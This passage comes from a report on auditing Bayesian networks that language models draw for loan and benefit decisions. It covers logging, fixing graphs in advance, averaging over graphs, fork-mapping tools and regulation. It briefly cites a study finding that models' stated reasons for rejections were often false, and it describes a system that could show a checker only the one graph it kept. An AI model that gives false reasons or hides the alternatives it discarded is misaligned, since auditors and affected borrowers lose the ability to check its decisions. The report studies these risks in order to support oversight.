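Fixing the main choices in advance can also reduce the variation. Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's documented method for analysing the red-card data and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original result. The test covered only one method and one dataset, but it suggests that a well-specified network leaves less room for hidden choices.

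The defence is much weaker for per-case networks, because each graph predicts the outcome for only one borrower. Suppose one graph gives an 83% chance of repayment and another gives 78%. If the borrower repays, the evidence favours the first graph only very slightly, by a ratio of 0.83/0.78, or about 1.06.

The lender can pool the predictions for thousands of borrowers, but this tests the procedure that writes the graphs, not any particular graph. A borrower would then have to trust a graph because a tested procedure produced it. In that case the graph's origin does matter, because the test provides little evidence about a graph from a different model version or prompt.

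Good results on average can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the system gives each of 1,000 borrowers an 80% chance of repaying, and 800 repay. If half of the borrowers wrote formal letters, and 75% of them repaid compared with 85% of the rest, the system overrated the formal writers and underrated the others. A checker would notice this only by comparing the two groups.

If a system writes five networks for a borrower and shows a checker only the one it kept, the checker can't tell whether the other four led to the same recommendation. If two networks recommended plan X and three recommended plan Y, the borrower's plan depended on which network the system happened to keep. The borrower's later repayment won't show which plan was better, because nobody will observe what would have happened under the other plan.

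When Markov equivalent graphs give different answers, as the arrears-first and plan-first graphs do, the lender needs an experiment or knowledge from outside the records to choose between them. Even a fixed graph and unlimited fresh records are not enough.

An explanation can help an audit even if it doesn't reveal why the model drew the graph. A checker can use the dates in the lender's files to test the claim that staff measured the arrears before choosing a plan. If the claim is true, it supports the arrow, whether or not it influenced the model. Reichenbach's distinction therefore applies to explanations too, and the parts most useful for an audit are the claims that someone can check.

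Many such claims are wrong, at least when they come from small models. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had models choose between short profiles and explain what was missing from one they had rejected. In a pilot with three models, about 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile contained the fact. When the complaint was correct, Rastogi added the missing fact and asked again. In one of three sets of runs, this changed the choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but the other two showed no significant effect. If a language model rejects the plan-first graph because "the file gives no date for the arrears", a checker should look for the date before accepting the reason.

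### Human modellers have hidden reasons too

An expert who draws a graph can't fully explain it either. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. Miao and colleagues point out that human analysts also rarely record every analysis they try and discard. A standard that required a complete and truthful account of every choice would rule out human modellers as well.

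It is less clear how much people's beliefs affect their results. The gap of 2.8 points between teams with opposite views on immigration comes from a recent analysis of a large project, but Bertran and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the same project that found only a weak link between beliefs and results. The agents' bias was also stronger than the human teams' when Miao and colleagues divided each estimate by its standard error. The gap between the two sides was then 5.7 for the agents and 0.6 for the human teams, so the agents' reports differed much more in how conclusive they looked.

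The way experts work also limits the damage. An expert usually draws one graph for many cases, which gives others time to criticise it and compare it with outcomes. Colleagues can ask the expert about a past case or a similar one and object if the answers conflict. An expert would need weeks to draw a hundred graphs to find a convenient one, whereas each agent in the immigration experiment ran its 100 analyses in about 15 minutes for $1.68. If many lenders use the same language model, its errors may affect all their borrowers in the same way, while experts at different lenders are more likely to make different mistakes.

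An auditor can give a language model thousands of pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's religion. The model can assess each application with no memory of the others, whereas a loan officer who saw both versions would probably notice. A lender can therefore learn more about what influences a language model than about what influences its own staff, as long as it can still run the version that made the decisions.

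## Audit procedures for the choices behind a network

An expert who reads a network can find many of its faults, such as a missing income variable. But in experiments with transparent models, people often overlooked visible errors.

### Do people notice errors in a model they can read?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw how the formula calculated them. People who saw a short version of the formula were better at guessing what it would predict. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula's prediction was far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the calculation corrected this mistake less than those who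 saw only the prediction.

Two follow-up experiments suggest remedies. People who could see the formula corrected its mistakes better when they had made their own estimates first. When a note pointed out the unusual apartments, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. The formula's extra detail had probably distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms.

A newer experiment found that showing people the assessments behind an AI system's advice can make the advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to detect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system. Some also saw the system's separate assessments of the photos and the technical data. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. People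 who saw the assessments agree followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing them disagree did not change people's decisions. A network in which every factor favours plan X might have the same effect on a loan officer as agreeing assessments, even if three of the factors are the same fact under different names.

Other results are more favourable. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people who could see how a model worked made slightly smaller errors when predicting demand for bicycles (109 on average, compared with 116). In preliminary results from *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), people improved on a model's predictions after studying explanations of it. But they correctly answered only about a third of the questions about where the model went wrong, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

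Visible errors can also make people less likely to accept a correct answer. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) examined models that first identify features people can understand and then predict from them. In one of two versions, each additional error in the features lowered by 28% the odds that people followed a correct prediction. In the other version, errors made almost no difference.

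Studies of Bayesian networks have mostly measured whether people find an explanation clear. In *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021) showed 20 people a network about a homicide and four explanations of the network. Eleven said the network itself gave the most insight, and 13 could not reach a conclusion from one of the explanations. The researchers did not check whether anyone had understood correctly. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (2024) also relied on ratings.

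Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Causal information changes how we reason*, measured whether people made the right choice. They gave 337 people questions about health and personal finance, some with a diagram of causes and effects designed to help. People chose correctly 50.1% of the time with a diagram and 61.6% of the time with no extra information. Those whose own beliefs partly differed from the information tended to have the most trouble. An earlier study, *How causal information affects decisions*, also found that such diagrams can make choices worse in familiar areas. A loan officer who reviews a graph about borrowers is in a similar position, with existing beliefs about the subject.

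Building a network seems to help more than looking at one. In *Individuals vs. BARD*, Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) gave three reasoning problems to 25 teams and 58 individuals. The teams built networks and exchanged anonymous comments, while the individuals used ordinary office software. The teams scored 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations higher. Teamwork accounts for some of this, but in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, individuals who built networks also did better, by 0.8 standard deviations.

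None of these experiments tested whether reviewers notice a wrong arrow in a graph that a language model drew. Still, the results suggest that the lender should have reviewers draw their own graph first and then explain every difference from the model's graph. The lender could test this by planting errors in some graphs, such as a reversed arrow between arrears and plan, and counting how many reviewers object.

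### What a log has to contain

Since reading is unreliable, an auditor also needs procedures that don't depend on someone spotting the error.

| Procedure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Log every step | What the system did, including graphs it rejected | Why the language model did it |
| Fix the graph before reading the case | That nothing in the case influenced the graph | That the graph is right |
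| Generate the graph many times | How much the decision varies between graphs | Errors that all the graphs share |
| Average over graphs | Which plan is better when several graphs remain plausible | Which graph is right |
| Compare with expert, random and fixed graphs | Whether the language model's graphs add anything | Whether one borrower's graph is right |
| Score predictions on new cases | Whether the probabilities are accurate on average | What would have happened under the other plan |

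The other procedures all depend on a good log. For each borrower, the lender should store:

- the full prompt, the settings and the exact version of the language model
- every reply, including rejected graphs and the reason for each rejection
- the rule for choosing records, with the records it left out as well as those it picked
- the states entered as evidence, with the passage in the letter that supports each one
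- the tables, the posterior and the rule that turned it into a decision

In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) show how to make such a log checkable. Their program stores every reply under a hash, a short code calculated from the prompt, the model's name, the input and the required format. If anyone changes one of these, the code changes. When someone reruns an unchanged step, the program returns the stored reply, so the result is identical even if the model would now answer differently. They also found that a model's name can later refer to a newer version, so their program now records the exact version each time.

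A log is useful only if it is complete. An employee could generate a hundred graphs outside the system and enter only the most convenient one. To make this harder, the system can record each request before it receives the reply, in a file that staff can't edit. An auditor can then compare the number of recorded requests with the language model provider's bill.

People who build Bayesian networks have not always documented them well either. In *Reporting Standards for Bayesian Network Modelling*, Barons, Hanea and colleagues (2025) argue for an agreed list of details that every publication must include, as is usual in medicine.

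### Fixing the graph before the case arrives

In BIRD, the language model lists the factors before it receives the case. The lender can likewise have the model draw the whole graph beforehand, from a general description of the decision. A program should save the graph with a timestamp so that an auditor can check that the model received the letter later.

The lender also has to fix the definitions, the cut-points, the rule for choosing records and the value of each outcome. The language model can adjust any of these that are left open to suit the case, for instance by picking convenient records.

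Someone could also generate several graphs beforehand and keep the one that usually favours the cheaper plan. The log would show this if it contained the rejected graphs.

### Twenty graphs for one borrower

Suppose the lender has the language model draw 20 graphs for the same decision, each in a separate session with the same prompt. The calculation recommends plan X with 14 of the graphs and plan Y with the other 6.

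The report should give both numbers, the prompt, the model version, and whether anyone discarded any graphs. It should also state how large the calculated advantage is in each graph and which choices separate the two groups:

| Graphs | What they have in common | Recommendation | Calculated advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Arrow from arrears to plan | Plan X | 5.4 percentage points |
| 4 | Arrow from plan to arrears | Plan Y | 4.6 percentage points |
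| 2 | No arrears variable | Plan Y | 4.6 percentage points |

This table is more useful than the vote because it shows that the lender has to find out whether staff measured the arrears before or after the plan began. If they measured them after, the 6 graphs give the right recommendation and the 14 give the wrong one.

The vote of 14 out of 20 estimates how often this language model, given this prompt, draws a graph that favours plan X. If the prompt described arrears as "current arrears", most of the graphs might favour plan Y. The vote does not give plan X a 70% chance of being better, because the graphs all come from one model with the same training and prompt, so they are not independent evidence about borrowers. Twenty graphs are also few even for estimating how often the model favours plan X, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 85%. With 1,400 of 2,000 graphs, it would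 narrow to 68–72%, but the lender would know no more about when staff measured the arrears. The share also leaves out the chance variation in the 700 records.

The lender can still use the vote to decide which cases need attention, for example by sending a case to a person unless at least 19 of 20 graphs agree. This would catch decisions that depend on which graph was drawn, but both the vote and an m-value computed from the same graphs would miss a mistake that all 20 graphs share.

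### Averaging over graphs

When several graphs remain plausible, the lender can calculate the result under each one and take a weighted average:

P(repaid | do(plan)) = Σ P(graph | records) × P(repaid | do(plan), graph)

The sum runs over the graphs, and the weights add up to one. Suppose a lending expert thinks the arrears-first graph is 70% likely to be right and the plan-first graph 30%:

- plan X: 0.7 × 0.833 + 0.3 × 0.780 = 0.817
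- plan Y: 0.7 × 0.779 + 0.3 × 0.826 = 0.793

Plan X is better on average if the arrears-first graph has a weight above 46%. The expert therefore only needs a reason to put the weight above or below that figure.

Choosing the weights is the hard part. By Bayes' rule, a graph's weight is proportional to its plausibility before anyone looks at the records, multiplied by how well it fits them. The arrears-first and plan-first graphs fit equally well, so the records leave their relative weights unchanged. If the lender used each graph's share of the 20 drawn graphs as its weight, it would be treating how often the language model produces a graph as the probability that the graph is correct.

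For graphs that are not Markov equivalent, the records can change the weights a lot. On the logarithmic score that ReActBN uses, the graph without an arrow from plan to repayment is 4.9 points better than the arrears-first graph, which corresponds to odds of about 130 to 1. If both graphs start out equally plausible, averaging them reduces plan X's advantage from 5.4 percentage points to less than 0.1. But the records can't rule out a difference of five percentage points. The result depends heavily on how strongly the score penalises extra arrows, so the report has to name the score.

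*ANCHOR* combines its two networks with this kind of weighted average, called a linear opinion pool. Whatever the method of combination, the report should include each graph's result as well as the combined result. Otherwise, a reader who sees 82% for plan X and 79% for plan Y can't tell that the graphs rank the plans differently.

### Comparisons and scores

To test whether the language model's graphs are worth using, the lender can run the same cases through graphs drawn by experts, a fixed graph, and random graphs. Experts also disagree, so several should draw graphs, without seeing the model's. The fixed graph shows how well the lender could do with one network for everybody. The lender can make random graphs by shuffling the variable names in the model's own graphs.

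The lender should test all the graphs with the same records, decision rule and number of attempts, and compare average results rather than the best result from each group. If the fixed graph does as well as the per-case graphs, the lender should use the fixed one because it is easier to check.

The lender also needs a measure of accuracy. One common choice is the Brier score, the average of

(predicted probability − outcome)²

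where the outcome is 1 for a borrower who repaid and 0 for one who did not. Lower scores are better. A prediction of 0.83 scores 0.03 if the borrower repays and 0.69 if not. Borrowers get the best expected score when the prediction equals their true chance of repaying, so the system gains nothing by exaggerating.

Small differences between two networks' scores take many cases to detect. Suppose 78% of borrowers repay, and one network predicts 0.78 for everyone while another predicts 0.83. Their scores differ by 0.0025 on average, and the lender would need about 2,150 borrowers for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

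The system must record each prediction before the outcome is known, and the lender must score every case, including those where the first graph failed and a template replaced it. The lender should also calculate separate scores for groups such as people who write formal letters. To compare the plans themselves, the lender would have to assign some borrowers to plans at random.

### Tools that map an agent's choices

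A person can compare 20 small graphs by hand, but not hundreds of long analyses. *ForkSCOPE*, which Balaji and colleagues presented in September 2026, organises such a collection automatically:

1. A language model divides each analysis script into lines that contain a decision and lines that don't, and matches the decisions to statements in the written report.
2. It groups decisions that do the same thing in different words.
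3. It decides which choices are alternatives by asking whether one competent analyst could make both in the same script. If not, they are rival answers to one question, called a fork.
4. People review doubtful cases, with links to the original code.

Balaji and colleagues applied this to 204 analyses by AI agents and 19 by human teams, all about whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. They found 317 forks. Only 17 were both common and contested, meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses reached them and gave divided answers. Bertran and colleagues' list of decisions for the same agents omitted 60% of the most common decision points. A lender that writes its own checklist of modelling choices may miss just as many.

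About 7–9% of the decisions were in the code but not in the report. This figure is uncertain because it roughly doubled when a different language model did the reading.

The map also varies, with repeated runs on identical input producing between 281 and 317 forks. But two independent runs agreed on every fork that more than ten analyses had reached, so the common forks are fairly reliable. The whole exercise cost $804. Balaji and colleagues have tested the tool on only one research question and have not yet studied whether it helps reviewers. A network already makes its variables and arrows explicit, so a similar tool would be most useful for definitions, cut-points and the selection of records.

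Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues tested whether people benefit from seeing the choices an agent did not make in *Agentic Path Maps* (2026). An Agentic Path Map displays alternative analyses with their results. In the experiment, 48 people with some knowledge of statistics stated a belief about a research question, looked at AI-generated analyses and then stated their belief again. In one condition, they saw a single analysis with an extreme result. In the other, they saw three or nine analyses and the choices that distinguished them.

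The researchers measured how far people moved towards the extreme result:

(final belief − first belief) / (displayed result − first belief)

If a loan officer first thinks plan X is 1 point better, sees a result of 5 points and ends at 4, the officer has moved 3 of the 4 points toward the result, so the value is 3/4. Seeing alternatives lowered this value by 0.28 on average, but people also spent about 138 seconds longer on the display and found the task harder. Three analyses gave most of the benefit of nine.

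Without such a display, few people think of alternatives. When asked what they would do next, only six of the 48 participants named a specific different variable or statistical model.

The experiment's design somewhat favoured the display, because the single analysis was always extreme and human experts had specified the alternatives. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also counted ending closer to the middle result as an improvement, although nobody knew the right answer. In the lender's case, the middle result from the 20 graphs favours plan X, which is the wrong choice if the plan came before the arrears.

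### The Glassbox proposal

Leonelli's Glassbox design avoids most of this work by not letting the language model draw the graph. It has three layers.

In the governance layer, people with authority approve the network. They may be experts in the field, legal authorities or auditors, and they decide on the variables, arrows and probabilities. They also set rules for changing the network, including who must approve a change and how the people affected learn about it.

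In the inference layer, the language model suggests states for the approved variables, and these states enter the network as virtual evidence. If the states conflict, the network prompts the model to reread part of the file, and if the conflict remains, the system reports it. Certain variables always stay in the calculation because a misreading could otherwise remove the variable that would have exposed it.

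The accountability layer stores the record of each decision for audits, objections and appeals. If the same conflict keeps appearing in the records, the institution can review the network, but the language model can't change the network.

Leonelli gives the full record for the hypothetical benefit claim in which the language model had to reread the evidence about income. Four conditions have arrows to eligibility, and employment also has an arrow to income.

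| Variable | What the language model reads | Result of the check | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Unemployed, with high confidence | Consistent | 0.91 |
| Income | Unclear | Flagged for rereading | None yet |
| Residence | Confirmed resident | Consistent | 0.97 |
| Contributions | 18 months confirmed | Consistent | 0.88 |
| Income, second reading | Not received | Consistent | 0.83 |
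| Eligibility | Not read from the file | Calculated | 0.87 |

An applicant who loses can object to a particular line, for instance by proving 24 months of contributions instead of 18. An auditor can compare the four conditions with the law.

An auditor should also question the last line. If the law requires all four conditions, eligibility can't be more probable than the least probable of them, which is 0.83. The calculated 0.87 means that the network gives some applicants a chance of being eligible without meeting all four. That may be correct, since income might only reduce a benefit, but the eligibility table would have to show it.

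Suppose parliament raises the required contributions from 12 months to 24 and nobody updates the network. The record for the applicant with 18 months would look the same as before, with a source for each state and a correct calculation, so the official reading it would have little reason to doubt it. The consistency check wouldn't catch the error, because it only compares the evidence with the network. This is the kind of error behind Leonelli's warning that a wrong graph can gain authority from its orderly results.

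Networks learned from past decisions carry a similar risk. If officials often wrongly refused people from a certain group, a program that learns from their decisions will treat membership of that group as a reason to refuse.

Glassbox is a proposal, and Leonelli states that nobody has built it as part of this work. The step from text to variables is unsolved, and Glassbox also lacks procedures for settling disagreements between experts and for helping judges or officials audit a network they did not design.

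### What a fixed network gives up

A network that people approved in advance can't account for circumstances they didn't think of. If a borrower writes that their partner is seriously ill and the network has no variable for illness, the most important fact in the letter has no effect. A network built for that case could include a variable for it.

But a new variable needs a probability table, and the lender may have few or no records of borrowers with sick partners. The probabilities would then come from the language model's general knowledge or from a handful of cases. Adding the variable would make the network look better suited to the borrower, but it might not make the prediction more accurate.

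The lender can keep some flexibility without letting the language model change the network. The model can list facts in the letter that match no approved variable, and a person can decide the case. If illness comes up often, the lender can add it to the next approved version and test that version on new borrowers. The model could also draw its own graph as a second opinion, and a person could review the cases where the recommendations differ.

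This takes staff time, and it suits repetitive decisions such as loans and benefits better than unusual ones. For a decision that a company makes only once, there is no fixed network, so people have to review the new graph, and the evidence for it will be weaker.

### What the rules require

Financial supervisors already expect banks to justify such choices. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement on model risk management (SS1/23) took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Under the statement, the choice of variables should be conceptually sound, the assumptions should be reasonable, and the documentation should be detailed enough for an independent expert to identify the main assumptions and replicate the results. A bank could meet these expectations fairly easily with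 one approved network. If it used a new network for each borrower, it would have to justify the variables every time or show that the procedure for choosing them is sound.

Under the EU's AI Act, systems that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits are high-risk. Their providers must document the key design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them, what the system optimises for, and how they obtained and selected the data. The systems must also log events automatically. These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

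The Act requires this documentation before a system goes on the market, but a per-case network doesn't exist until a borrower applies. A provider could describe the prompt, the language model and the checks in detail without documenting the reasons for any single graph. Leonelli points out that the Act also doesn't specify how an institution should govern this kind of probability model. The Act requires logs, but it doesn't explicitly require a lender to keep the graphs its system rejected.
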